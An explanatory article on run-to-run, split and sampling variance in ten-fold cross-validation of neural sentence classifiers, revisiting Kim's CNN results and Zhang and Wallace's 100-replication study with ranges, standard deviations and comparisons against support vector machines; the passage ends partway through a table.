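# Why mean cross-validation accuracy misleads for neural text classifiers, and what replicated runs, ranges and AUC change

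## Cross-validation, neural text classifiers and randomness in training

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail. For small datasets, researchers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy on new text by cross-validation, in which they train and test it several times on different parts of the same data and average the scores. Training a neural network involves random choices, so a second run of the same program on the same data generally gives a different average. The figure in a results table is therefore one of many that the program could have produced, and a small lead of one classifier over another may be due to chance.

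Classifying the sentiment of film reviews is a standard example of text classification. Hugging Face distributes a dataset of labelled sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A sentence saying that the film *Elling* "never gets too cloying" is labelled positive, and one calling a Star Wars film a "lumbering, wheezy drag" is labelled negative. The classifier receives the words of a sentence and outputs a label, and its accuracy is the share of sentences for which that output matches the dataset's label. Counting positive and negative words is not enough, because "cloying" is a negative word but the sentence about *Elling* uses it in a compliment.

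Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, collected 10,662 such snippets and gave each the label of the review it came from. Each of the two labels has 5,331 snippets, according to TensorFlow's *rotten tomatoes* page. Pang and Lee wanted the snippets to train a simple classifier that would find positive sentences in full-length reviews. They ran their main evaluation on the full-length reviews, so the snippets came without a standard test set.

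### Ten-fold cross-validation

Later researchers turned the snippets into a benchmark called MR and used ten-fold cross-validation to score classifiers on it.

1. Shuffle the 10,662 sentences and cut them into ten parts of about 1,066 each. These parts are the folds.
2. Put fold 1 aside, train a classifier on the other nine folds (about 9,596 sentences), and record its accuracy on fold 1.
3. Discard that classifier and train a new one from scratch with fold 2 aside. Continue until every fold has served once as the test set.
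4. Average the ten accuracies. The result is the cross-validation mean.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write the same quantity as an average over the n sentences. Let eᵢ be 1 if the classifier trained without sentence i gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The cross-validation error is (1/n) Σ eᵢ, and with equal folds the mean accuracy is one minus this error.

Cross-validation is attractive for small datasets because it uses every sentence for testing. Suppose a researcher held back a single tenth of MR and the classifier's true accuracy was 81%. By the binomial formula √(p(1 − p)/n), the random choice of those 1,066 test sentences would typically shift the measured accuracy by about 1.2 points. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that this formula matched the variation they observed on three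 classification tasks. For a tenth of another common benchmark, a collection of 3,775 customer reviews, the formula gives about 2 points. Cross-validation reduces this error by testing on the whole dataset, though usually by less than the formula implies, because the ten classifiers share most of their training data.

*A Sentimental Education* (Pang and Lee, 2004) had already reported ten-fold cross-validation averages on film reviews. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) tested a neural network on seven datasets and used ten-fold cross-validation on the four, including MR, that had no standard test set. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) cites work by Ron Kohavi showing that ten folds with balanced classes give fairly good estimates. These estimates tend to be slightly pessimistic,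 because each classifier trains on only 90% of the data and accuracy generally improves with more data (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024).

Researchers still use cross-validation, although TensorFlow's packaged copy of MR now has a fixed split of 8,530 training, 1,066 validation and 1,066 test sentences. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) used ten-fold cross-validation to score twelve methods, including fine-tuned large language models, on 19 datasets, among them MR and most of the others Kim used.

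### A small convolutional network

Kim's network is also the one that Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran again and again to see how much its scores moved. It first replaces each word with a vector of 300 numbers, which an earlier program, word2vec, computed from 100 billion words of Google News. A 20-word sentence becomes a matrix A with 20 rows and 300 columns. A filter is a smaller matrix of weights, w, that covers h neighbouring rows at a time and slides down the sentence. At position i the network computes

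cᵢ = f(w · A[i : i+h−1] + b)

The filter multiplies each of its weights by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies f, which replaces negative results with zero. A filter of height 3 produces 18 values for a 20-word sentence. The network keeps only the largest, which measures how well the best-matching three-word phrase fits the filter, regardless of where the phrase appears in the sentence. The network has 100 filters for each of the heights 3, 4 and 5, so it represents every sentence as 300 numbers. A final layer turns weighted sums of these numbers into a probability for each label.

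Training adjusts the network's weights to find good values for them. The filters alone have 360,000 weights. The program takes 50 sentences at a time (a mini-batch), measures how far the probabilities are from the true labels, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called stochastic gradient descent.

### Where chance enters

Several steps in this training depend on random numbers:

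- The filters and the final layer start from random weights. So do the vectors of words that word2vec lacks, which by Kim's counts are 2,317 of the 18,765 words in MR.
- The program shuffles the training sentences, and their order determines which ones share a mini-batch and which come late.
- Dropout, a guard against fitting the quirks of the training data, sets a random half of the 300 features to zero at each training step.
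- Early stopping ends training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving. For MR this set is a random 10% of the training sentences, about 960 of them.

Zhang and Wallace attribute the variation in their scores to gradient descent, dropout and initial weights, but do not mention the validation slice. Unlike those three, a new slice changes which sentences the model is trained on. Choosing the slice is still part of the randomness in training, because the program draws it from the nine training folds and the test fold stays the same.

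These choices matter because gradient descent on a neural network can settle at many different sets of weights, some of which do worse than others on new text, as Reimers and Gurevych (2018) point out in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*.

A computer's random number generator starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Kim used the same folds and initial values for every variant of the network so that these would not cause differences between variants. The variants might still rank differently with other folds and initial values.

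A seed also fixes only the random choices that the code connects to it. In the experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that combine images with text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling of the data. All the runs in a group therefore went through the data in the same order, so the spread between them is at best a lower bound on the full variation. Fixing every seed still does not make runs identical, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Bouthillier and colleagues trained 200 times with every seed fixed to measure this numerical noise. *The FID Lottery* (2026) used a similar control with 24 retrainings of an image generator, and the results suggested that most of the variation came from the intended random draws and little from rounding.

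Newer text classifiers are usually made by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, which means training it further on the task. This step also involves chance. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per dataset with identical settings but different seeds, which controlled the order of examples, dropout and the initial weights of the new final layer. Sometimes a different seed makes training fail. Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa-large on a two-way classification task. Training succeeded with seed 42, but with seed 132 the model collapsed and gave every input the same label.

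Pretraining has its own seeds, each of which sets both the initial weights and the data order. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) crossed seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds and traced most of the variation in the outcome to pretraining. A researcher who downloads one pretrained model and varies only the fine-tuning seed cannot observe the variation that comes from pretraining.

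A support vector machine, a standard text classifier before neural networks took over, has none of this randomness in training. It finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin, and the fitting method is deterministic, so the same data and settings always produce the same result. Zhang and Wallace therefore cross-validated their support vector machines once and replicated only the network. Splitting the data into different folds would still change the support vector machine's scores.

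### Trained models and learning procedures

The word "model" is often used for both a trained model and a learning procedure. A trained model is the set of weights that a single run produces. A learning procedure is everything that turns training data into a trained model, including the architecture, the optimiser and the settings. Because training involves randomness, the same procedure can produce different trained models. Reimers and Gurevych, who call the two a "model" and a "learning approach", stress that a better trained model does not prove a better procedure, because the weaker procedure may have had luckier random numbers.

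Dietterich illustrates the difference between a classifier and a learning procedure with two products. One company sells an instrument that classifies blood cells. It ships a single classifier and needs to know how accurate that classifier is. Another sells an e-mail program whose junk filter retrains on each user's mail, so that company ships a learning procedure.

Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models and keeps none of them, so its average is most naturally read as an estimate of how well the training procedure performs. Bates and colleagues proved a version of this for ordinary linear regression, where cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the one model fitted to the data at hand.

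### Run-to-run, split and sampling variance

The table below gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for one learning procedure on a dataset like MR.

| Test fold | First run | Same folds, new seed | Same sentences, new folds | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| 2 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| 4 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
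| 5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| 6 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| 7 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| 8 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| 9 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 79.5 |
| 10 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Mean | 81.3 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 80.6 |

Run-to-run variance is the variation in score when only the random choices in training change. Scores on single folds differ by up to 0.7 points between the first run and the run with a new seed, while the mean differs by 0.2 because the increases and decreases partly cancel. For a support vector machine, these two columns would be identical.

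Split variance is the variation in score when the division into training and test data changes. With new folds, fold 1 contains different sentences, so only the mean scores are comparable, and they differ by 0.1. Changing the training sentences also changes the path a network takes through training, so the difference after a single new split includes some run-to-run variance as well as split variance.

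Sampling variance is the variation that would appear if someone drew a new dataset from the same source, such as another 10,662 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes. The last column represents this hypothetical case. A researcher with one dataset cannot observe this variance directly and has to infer it by treating the dataset as a random sample, as Bouthillier and colleagues do. Dietterich adds that if a fixed share of the test labels is wrong, no procedure can get its error rate below that share. This is relevant to MR, where each label describes a whole review and may not fit the snippet.

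Three statistics describe such scatter. Suppose the researcher runs the whole cross-validation five times on the same folds and gets means of 81.3, 81.1, 81.4, 80.9 and 81.3, which average 81.2. The standard deviation measures the typical distance of a single result from that average. For m results xᵢ with average x̄ it is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (m − 1) )

and comes to 0.2 points here. The standard error is the standard deviation of the average itself, s/√m, or about 0.09, and it shrinks as the researcher averages more independent runs. The range is the lowest and highest value seen, here 80.9 to 81.4. Zhang and Wallace report the range, printing each mean with the minimum and maximum in brackets.

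The formula gives a different result if it uses the ten fold scores of the first run. Their standard deviation is 1.0, five times as large, because some folds are harder than others, and all five replications share the same hard folds. Dividing it by √10 would not give a sound standard error, because the fold scores are not independent. Any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds.

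Suppose a results table gives procedure A 81.3% and procedure B 80.9%. Whether that lead shows A is better depends on how broad the claim is. If the claim is that A does better on these ten folds, the only uncertainty comes from run-to-run variance, and enough replications with new seeds will resolve it. If the claim is about this dataset however it is split, the lead must also hold on new folds. Dietterich's paper deals with a broader claim, that A would produce more accurate classifiers than B from new training sets of the same size and kind. That claim is also subject to sampling variance, which no amount of retraining on the same 10,662 sentences can remove.

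## One hundred cross-validations on the same folds

Kim published a single score for each version of the convolutional network on each dataset. The static version keeps the word2vec vectors fixed and trains only the filters and the final layer. The non-static version also trains the vectors, so that "good" and "bad", which are close neighbours in word2vec, can move apart. The multichannel version has two copies of the vectors and trains one of them. On the four datasets without a standard test set, each score is the mean of a single cross-validation.

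| Dataset | Static | Non-static | Multichannel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 81.0 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| MPQA (short opinion phrases) | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.4 |

The largest gap in any row is 0.7 points. Kim concluded that adjusting the vectors brings further gains, and called the results for the multichannel version mixed. Without a second run of any version, a reader cannot tell how much the 81.5 on MR might vary between runs.

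### What equal folds and equal starting weights remove

How much Kim's equal folds and starting weights help depends on whether luck that favours one version also favours another. Let σA and σB be the standard deviations of two versions' scores over many random draws, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores when both versions use the same draw. The variance of A's lead over B is then

Var(A − B) = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

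Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2 points. With ρ = 0, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.28 points, the same as if each version used its own random draw. With ρ = 0.9, it falls to 0.09. A negative ρ would make the lead noisier than separate draws would.

Shared folds probably make the versions' scores highly correlated, because a fold full of ambiguous sentences lowers all of them. Shared starting weights are less certain to help. The non-static version updates its word vectors from the first mini-batch, so its training soon diverges from the static version's, and weights that suit one may not suit the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured such correlations in an economic simulation run with and without an extra government policy. Over 22 shared seeds they lay between 0.68 and 0.99, possibly because each seed led both runs to the same broad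 kind of outcome. Sentence classifiers may behave differently. Estimating ρ for them takes several seeds, and Kim's comparison has only one draw per version.

Kim's list of controls also omits mini-batch order, dropout and the choice of validation sentences. In the code Kim later released, the dropout generator takes its seed from the generator that draws the layer weights, so repeating the weights can also repeat the dropout masks.

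Treating both versions the same way does not remove luck that favors only one of them. If the chosen starting weights happened to suit the non-static network but not the static one, the 0.5-point lead on MR includes the effect of that luck, and a single draw of weights cannot show how large the effect is. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible, but *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017) points out that there is no justification for choosing one seed value over another. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists a fixed seed "for replicability" among the risky uses of seeds.

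In the notes to the released code, Kim has since acknowledged that the paper was "missing a lot of things like ablation studies and variance in performance", explaining that without a GPU at the time, Kim could not run many experiments. The released code also draws different folds from those in the paper, and Kim tells users only to expect more than 81% on MR from the non-static version. The notes include sample logs from a CPU run and a GPU run. After one pass through the data, the two runs have almost the same training accuracy (81.79% and 81.80%), which suggests that they started from the same random numbers. Their validation accuracies already differ by 0.9 points, with the CPU run ahead. Two passes later, the GPU run leads by 0.4 points.

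### The replication experiment

Zhang and Wallace set out to measure the variance that earlier work had not reported. They used Kim's settings as their baseline.

1. Cut each dataset into ten folds and keep those folds for the whole study.
2. Run ten-fold cross-validation with the baseline settings and record the mean of the ten scores.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 100 cross-validation means, letting the random choices in training change each time.
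4. Report the average of the 100 means and their range.

This is fixed-fold replication, so the spread of the 100 means comes from training alone. It required training 1,000 networks per dataset for the non-static version and another 1,000 for the static one. One cross-validation on the SST-1 dataset took about an hour on a graphics processor. Running 100 replications of every other setting they wanted to try would have taken too long, so Zhang and Wallace ran ten of each. A decade later, *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) also retrained each model with 100 seeds, on tasks that included sentiment analysis.

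The study covers Kim's seven datasets and two more. The table gives the non-static network's baseline results as accuracies in per cent, except on Irony. Ironic sentences are a small minority in that dataset, so Zhang and Wallace used AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random ironic sentence above a random non-ironic one.

| Dataset | Content | Average | Lowest | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
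| MR | Film reviews, two labels | 81.24 | 80.69 | 81.56 | 0.87 |
| SST-1 | Film reviews, five grades | 47.08 | 46.42 | 48.01 | 1.59 |
| SST-2 | Film reviews, two labels, neutral ones removed | 85.49 | 85.03 | 85.90 | 0.87 |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentences | 93.20 | 92.97 | 93.45 | 0.48 |
| TREC | Questions of six types | 91.54 | 91.15 | 91.92 | 0.77 |
| CR | Customer reviews, two labels | 83.92 | 82.95 | 84.56 | 1.61 |
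| MPQA | Opinion phrases, about three words long | 89.32 | 88.84 | 89.73 | 0.89 |
| Opi | Sentences from user reviews, 51 topics | 64.93 | 64.23 | 65.58 | 1.35 |
| Irony (AUC) | Sentences from Reddit, ironic or not | 67.07 | 65.60 | 69.00 | 3.40 |

Zhang and Wallace write that the range is up to 1.5 points. The table shows slightly larger ranges for CR (1.61) and SST-1 (1.59), and a range more than twice as large for the AUC on Irony.

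On MR, the non-static network's scores range from 80.69 to 81.56 when only the random choices in training change. All three of Kim's MR scores fall within that range, so the order of the three versions could have come from chance. However, the versions shared folds and starting weights, which may have made the differences between them vary less than the separate scores.

*Lexicon Integrated CNN Models with Attention for Sentiment Analysis* (2016), by another group, reports variation of a similar size, with a new seed sometimes changing the results of a sentence-classifying convolutional network by more than 1%. The researchers trained each model with ten seeds to reduce this effect. On one of their two tasks, the baseline varied more than the proposed models, so the spread measured for one network may not apply to the models it is compared with.

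The average scores in the table can't be used to check Kim's, because Zhang and Wallace prepared and split the data differently. On the two SST datasets, they trained only on whole sentences, while Kim also trained on phrases. For TREC, they used cross-validation instead of the standard 500-question test set that Kim used.

### The network against support vector machines

People often run such comparisons to decide whether a neural network is worth using instead of a simpler method. Zhang and Wallace gave support vector machines three kinds of input: counts of words and word pairs, the average of a sentence's word2vec vectors, and both together. The next table compares the network with the best of the three. A positive number means the network did better.

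| Dataset | Best support vector machine | Average lead | Lead in the network's worst pass | Lead in its best pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 79.67 | +1.57 | +1.02 | +1.89 |
| SST-1 | 44.34 | +2.74 | +2.08 | +3.67 |
| SST-2 | 83.30 | +2.19 | +1.73 | +2.60 |
| Subj | 91.74 | +1.46 | +1.23 | +1.71 |
| TREC | 87.95 | +3.59 | +3.20 | +3.97 |
| CR | 81.31 | +2.61 | +1.64 | +3.25 |
| MPQA | 89.70 | −0.38 | −0.86 | +0.03 |
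| Opi | 62.46 | +2.47 | +1.77 | +3.12 |
| Irony (AUC) | 66.74 | +0.33 | −1.14 | +2.26 |

On seven of the nine datasets, the network outscores the other method even in its worst pass, so any one of the 100 cross-validations would have ranked the two in the same order. Its lead never drops below 1 point on MR or 3 points on TREC.

On Irony, the support vector machine's score of 66.74 lies inside the network's range. A researcher who ran the cross-validation once could have reported the network 1.1 points behind or 2.3 points ahead, with the same program, data and folds. The network's average over 100 passes is only a third of a point higher than the support vector machine's score.

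The result on MPQA is nearly the reverse of the seven clear cases. The support vector machine's 89.70 is almost at the top of the network's range, and the best of the 100 passes beats it by 0.03. Another version of the network, with static vectors and 600 filters of each height, beat the support vector machine in all ten of its passes, which ranged from 89.74 to 90.02. But that setting is one of dozens in the appendix, and choosing it after seeing its test scores would give the network an unfair advantage.

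The table gives the support vector machine a small advantage of the same kind, because it shows only the best of three versions. This makes the network's seven clear wins slightly stronger. The choice of version matters on Irony, where the other two scored 65.74 and 65.58. The lower score, from the version using averaged word vectors, is just below the network's worst pass, so a researcher who had tried only that version would have counted Irony as an eighth clear win. These results all come from one division into folds, and Zhang and Wallace do not state whether the two kinds of classifier shared the same ten folds.

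The replications also bear on Kim's larger claim that the network beat the best earlier results on four of seven tasks. On MR, CR and MPQA, Kim's best version led the strongest earlier method by 2.0 to 2.4 points. Even the lowest scores from Zhang and Wallace's 100 passes are higher than those earlier results, though on CR the difference is only 82.95 to 82.7. Kim's fourth win was on SST-2, by 0.3 points, but differences in training data rule out even a rough check there.

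### Choosing the word vectors

Differences between two versions of the same network are usually smaller than those between a network and a support vector machine. Zhang and Wallace replaced word2vec with GloVe, a set of vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text, and changed nothing else. They ran this version ten times and the word2vec version 100 times.

| Dataset | word2vec | GloVe | Ranges |
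|---|---|---|---|
| SST-1 | 47.08 (46.42–48.01) | 45.65 (45.09–45.94) | Separate, word2vec higher |
| TREC | 91.54 (91.15–91.92) | 90.38 (90.19–90.59) | Separate, word2vec higher |
| Subj | 93.20 (92.97–93.45) | 93.64 (93.51–93.77) | Separate, GloVe higher |
| MR | 81.24 (80.69–81.56) | 81.03 (80.68–81.48) | Overlap |
| SST-2 | 85.49 (85.03–85.90) | 85.22 (85.04–85.48) | Overlap |
| CR | 83.92 (82.95–84.56) | 84.33 (84.00–84.67) | Overlap |
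| MPQA | 89.32 (88.84–89.73) | 89.57 (89.31–89.78) | Overlap |
| Opi | 64.93 (64.23–65.58) | 65.68 (65.29–66.19) | Overlap |
| Irony (AUC) | 67.07 (65.60–69.00) | 67.20 (66.45–67.96) | Overlap |

On SST-1, TREC and Subj, every pass with one set of vectors, word2vec or GloVe, beat every pass with the other. Word2vec did better on two of these datasets and GloVe on the third, so these three alone give good support to Zhang and Wallace's conclusion that the better choice depends on the dataset.

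On the other six datasets, a single pass of each version could have put either one ahead. On CR, a lucky word2vec pass and an unlucky GloVe pass would put word2vec 0.6 points ahead, and the opposite luck would put it 1.7 behind. The averages can still differ reliably when single passes do not, so overlapping ranges do not show that the two sets of vectors are equally good. The size of the lead also does not reliably predict whether the ranges overlap. GloVe leads by 0.44 points on Subj and 0.75 on Opi, but only the Subj ranges are separate, because scores on Subj vary so little.

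Zhang and Wallace also joined the two sets into vectors of 600 numbers and saw no general benefit. The joint vectors had the highest average on CR (84.65) and Subj (93.66), but their ranges on both datasets overlap with those of GloVe alone.

The appendix lets readers revisit Kim's comparison of static and non-static vectors. It gives results for both versions with the baseline settings in five experiments of ten replications each. Four of the five experiments include Subj.

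| Dataset | Static, Kim | Non-static, Kim | Static, averages of ten | Non-static, averages of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 81.0 | 81.5 | 80.60 to 80.66 | 81.16 to 81.33 |
| Subj | 93.0 | 93.4 | 92.83 to 92.89 | 93.13 to 93.20 |
| CR | 84.7 | 84.3 | 83.38 to 83.53 | 83.81 to 83.93 |
| MPQA | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.53 to 89.66 | 89.21 to 89.39 |

The non-static version's advantage on MR and Subj holds up in every experiment. On CR, Kim reported the static version 0.4 points ahead, but with replication it is about 0.4 points behind. Run-to-run variance may not fully explain this reversal. Kim's 84.7 for the static version is higher than any static pass in these five experiments (the best is 84.06), so different folds or other set-up differences probably contributed.

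On MPQA, the static version beats the non-static one by 0.15 to 0.34 points in all five experiments, which agrees with the tiny lead Kim reported. Zhang and Wallace nevertheless write that the non-static version did better "uniformly". Their results contradict this on one dataset, which readers can see only because the paper reports both versions.

### One setting, seven results

Several of these experiments retested the baseline network without drawing attention to it. To study dropout, for example, Zhang and Wallace tried rates from 0 to 0.9 and left everything else at the baseline. The baseline rate is 0.5, so the column for 0.5 describes the same learning procedure as the original 100 replications. Five other experiments also include a run with the baseline settings: 100 filters of each height, the function that replaces negative values with zero (ReLU), one maximum per filter, dropout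 of 0.5, and a limit of 3 on the size of the final layer's weights. The differences between the seven results show how much an average can vary when the learning procedure stays the same.

| What the experiment varied | Baseline value | MR | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (100 replications) | – | 81.24 (80.69–81.56) | 83.92 (82.95–84.56) |
| Filters per height | 100 | 81.17 (81.00–81.38) | 83.86 (83.52–84.15) |
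| Function applied to filter outputs | ReLU | 81.16 (80.81–83.38) | 83.83 (83.18–84.21) |
| Stretch of sentence per maximum | Whole sentence | 81.28 (81.16–81.54) | 83.93 (83.48–84.39) |
| Number of maxima kept | 1 | 81.25 (81.00–81.47) | 83.81 (83.44–84.37) |
| Dropout rate | 0.5 | 81.33 (81.02–81.74) | 83.92 (83.12–84.34) |
| Limit on final-layer weights | 3 | 81.29 (80.96–81.59) | 83.89 (83.24–84.47) |

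Averaging repeated passes reduces the variation in results. In the six smaller experiments on CR, single passes range from 83.12 to 84.47, a spread of 1.35 points, while the averages of ten passes range from 83.81 to 83.93, a spread of 0.12. On MR the seven averages span 0.17 points, and on the other five datasets with seven results they span between 0.08 (Subj) and 0.31 (SST-2).

Opi and Irony appear in fewer of the printed tables, but the 2017 conference version of the paper gives a second result for each, from the experiment on the function applied to filter outputs. On Opi the two averages are close, 64.93 and 65.02. On Irony they are 67.07 and 66.46, a gap of 0.61, which is about twice the largest spread on any other dataset. Zhang and Wallace do not comment on it. The support vector machine scores 66.74 on Irony, so the network leads by 0.33 on the first average and trails by 0.28 on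 the second, and even averages of replicated cross-validations do not settle which model does better on this dataset.

### Misprints

Some of the printed ranges cannot be right. In the table above, the ReLU result for MR has a maximum of 83.38, although no other pass of that setting exceeds 81.74. The ReLU result for SST-2 has a minimum of 85.93, which is above its maximum of 85.66. Both errors are still in the conference version. One baseline result for TREC has an average of 91.56, which is below its minimum of 91.67, and a result for the static network on SST-2 has a maximum of 94.70 with an average of 84.37.

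Two further errors are harder to spot. The appendix has separate tables for the effect of the weight limit on the static and non-static networks, but every row with a limit from 1 to 30 is identical in the two. The figures fit the non-static network, so the static results appear to be missing. The comparison of static and non-static vectors above therefore leaves this experiment out. The second error is in the results for the non-static network on MR with neither dropout nor a weight limit, where one table gives 81.15 and another gives 80.19, which is the static network's result.

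None of these errors affects the baseline ranges or the comparisons with support vector machines and GloVe. But they matter to anyone who takes a minimum or maximum from the appendix, because one wrong digit can make a range several times too wide. Printing the average beside the range lets readers spot many such errors.

### The advice applied to its authors

Zhang and Wallace end with recommendations for using such a network. They suggest starting from the baseline with non-static word2vec or GloVe vectors, searching for the best single filter height and then trying combinations near it, and varying the number of filters. They also recommend keeping one maximum per filter and using little or no dropout. Finally, they call considering variance "imperative" and ask researchers to replicate cross-validation and report variances and ranges. In the conference version, they write only that variances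 and ranges "should be considered". That version also omits the account of the 100 replications but keeps the ranges, so its readers would naturally assume that the baseline had ten replications like everything else.

The search for the best filter heights on MR shows how hard the last recommendation is to follow. These are some of the combinations they tried, with 100 filters for each height listed:

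| Filter heights | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 81.73 | 81.33–81.94 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 81.69 | 81.27–81.93 |
| 7 | 81.65 | 81.45–81.85 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 81.63 | 81.33–82.08 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | 81.62 | 81.38–81.72 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 81.57 | 81.31–81.80 |
| 3, 4, 5 (baseline) | 81.24 | 80.69–81.56 |

Zhang and Wallace name the first row, 400 filters of height 7, as the best strategy. It leads the second row by 0.04 points and the third by 0.08. When they reran the baseline on MR without changing anything, its averages differed by up to 0.17. The data therefore give no reason to prefer 400 filters of height 7 to 100 of them, and the smaller network trains faster. They also write in their summary that several good heights "always" beat the single best one, but in this table height 7 alone has a higher average than four of the six combinations. The conference version omits the rows for 7, 8,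 9 and 5, 6, 7 from its table, although its text still names both combinations among the best.

The results give more support to the broader advice to search for a good height. Height 7 alone averages 81.65 on MR, where none of the seven baseline results is above 81.33. The same comparison supports leaving out the function that replaces negative values with zero, which they recommend only tentatively. This change raised the average on CR to 84.55, well above the highest baseline average of 83.93. Some other choices make an obvious difference. For example, filters that look at one word at a time reach only 77.85 on MR, and their best pass is more than 2 points below the worst pass at height 3.

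Keeping one maximum per filter is also sound advice, but the paper overstates the evidence when it claims that this method beats all alternatives on every dataset. Taking a separate maximum from each stretch of 30 positions gave 47.02 on SST-1, against 47.00 for a single maximum, and using stretches of 10 tied with the single maximum on MPQA at 89.39. On MR, a single maximum is clearly better than one from every 3 positions (81.28 against 79.75), and the ranges don't overlap.

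Dropout is the clearest case of replication overturning one of Kim's findings. Kim wrote that dropout consistently improved performance by a relative 2 to 4%, which on MR would be at least 1.6 points. In the replicated runs, a dropout rate of 0.5 improved accuracy on SST-1 by 1.25 points over no dropout, a relative gain of 2.7%. On the other six of Kim's datasets, the two settings differed by at most 0.15 points, and on three of them average accuracy was higher without dropout. In the notes to the released code, Kim accepts that some of the paper's conclusions "were premature", giving the example that regularization, which includes dropout, does not always seem to help.

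## How to read a mean, a minimum and a maximum

Zhang and Wallace summarise the baseline network's 100 replications on MR as 81.24 (80.69, 81.56). The width of the range in brackets depends on the number of runs as well as on how much the scores vary, so it is easy to misread.

### Ranges widen with more runs

Another run can extend a range but never shrink it. Oregon State University's *Publications and Resources on Statistical Process Control (SPC)* lists the average width of the range for different numbers of runs, assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution:

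| Runs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average width, in standard deviations | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 3.08 | 4.09 | 5.02 |

The width of the range between the minimum and maximum grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of runs, according to *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025). Going from 10 runs to 100 makes it about 63% wider on average, even though the learning procedure hasn't changed.

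Dividing a published range by the multiplier for its number of runs gives an estimate of the standard deviation. For the MR baseline this is 0.87/5.02, or about 0.17 points. Ten replications of the network with a single filter height of 7 ranged from 81.45 to 81.85, so its estimate is 0.40/3.08, or about 0.13 points. The baseline's range is more than twice as wide, but much of the difference comes from having ten times as many runs.

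*Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2014) proposed this conversion for medical reviews because some clinical trials report only a median, minimum and maximum. In the paper's simulations, the conversion was nearly unbiased for normal data and about 5% off for skewed data. A common older rule divides every range by four, which is right for about 27 observations. Here it would give standard deviations of 0.22 for the baseline and 0.10 for height 7, making the baseline look more than twice as noisy.

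Zhang and Wallace's repeated baselines can be used to check the conversion from range to standard deviation on real scores. On MR, after excluding the batch with the misprinted maximum, the remaining five batches of ten have an average range of 0.52 points, which converts to a standard deviation of 0.17, the same as in the 100 runs. On CR, the six batches and the 100 runs both give a standard deviation of 0.32.

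A single range from ten runs gives a much rougher estimate of the standard deviation. According to a table from the University of York, the range of ten standard normal scores averages 3.08 and has a standard deviation of about 0.80, so the estimate is uncertain by about a quarter. Taken one at a time, the five MR batches would have given estimates from 0.12 to 0.23. The 0.13 for height 7 is therefore poor evidence that longer filters make training steadier.

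### Overlap and difference

The ranges for height 7 and the baseline on MR overlap between 81.45 and 81.56. Their averages differ by 0.41 points, and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.17²/100 + 0.13²/10) ≈ 0.045

The lead is therefore about nine standard errors. If the true standard deviation for height 7 is 0.17, like the baseline's, the lead is still about seven standard errors. Zhang and Wallace found height 7 by trying nine single heights, and the best of nine results is usually partly due to luck, but luck typically adds only one or two standard errors.

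The ranges overlap because they describe single passes. If scores are normally distributed with these standard deviations, a randomly chosen baseline pass would score higher than a randomly chosen height-7 pass about 3% of the time.

Whether two ranges overlap also depends on the number of replications behind each. On Subj, the lowest GloVe accuracy (93.51) is just above the highest word2vec accuracy (93.45), but GloVe had only ten replications. With 100, its range would probably have widened to about 93.43 to 93.85 and overlapped word2vec's, even though the 0.44-point difference in averages would have been just as real.

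A reader who checks only whether the ranges overlap can miss a lot in the comparison of static and non-static word vectors on MPQA. Zhang and Wallace ran both versions with eight different numbers of filters, ten replications each.

| Filters per height | Static | Non-static | Static lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.28 (89.04–89.45) | 89.02 (88.89–89.19) | 0.26 |
| 50 | 89.53 (89.31–89.72) | 89.21 (88.97–89.41) | 0.32 |
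| 100 | 89.55 (89.18–89.81) | 89.21 (88.90–89.51) | 0.34 |
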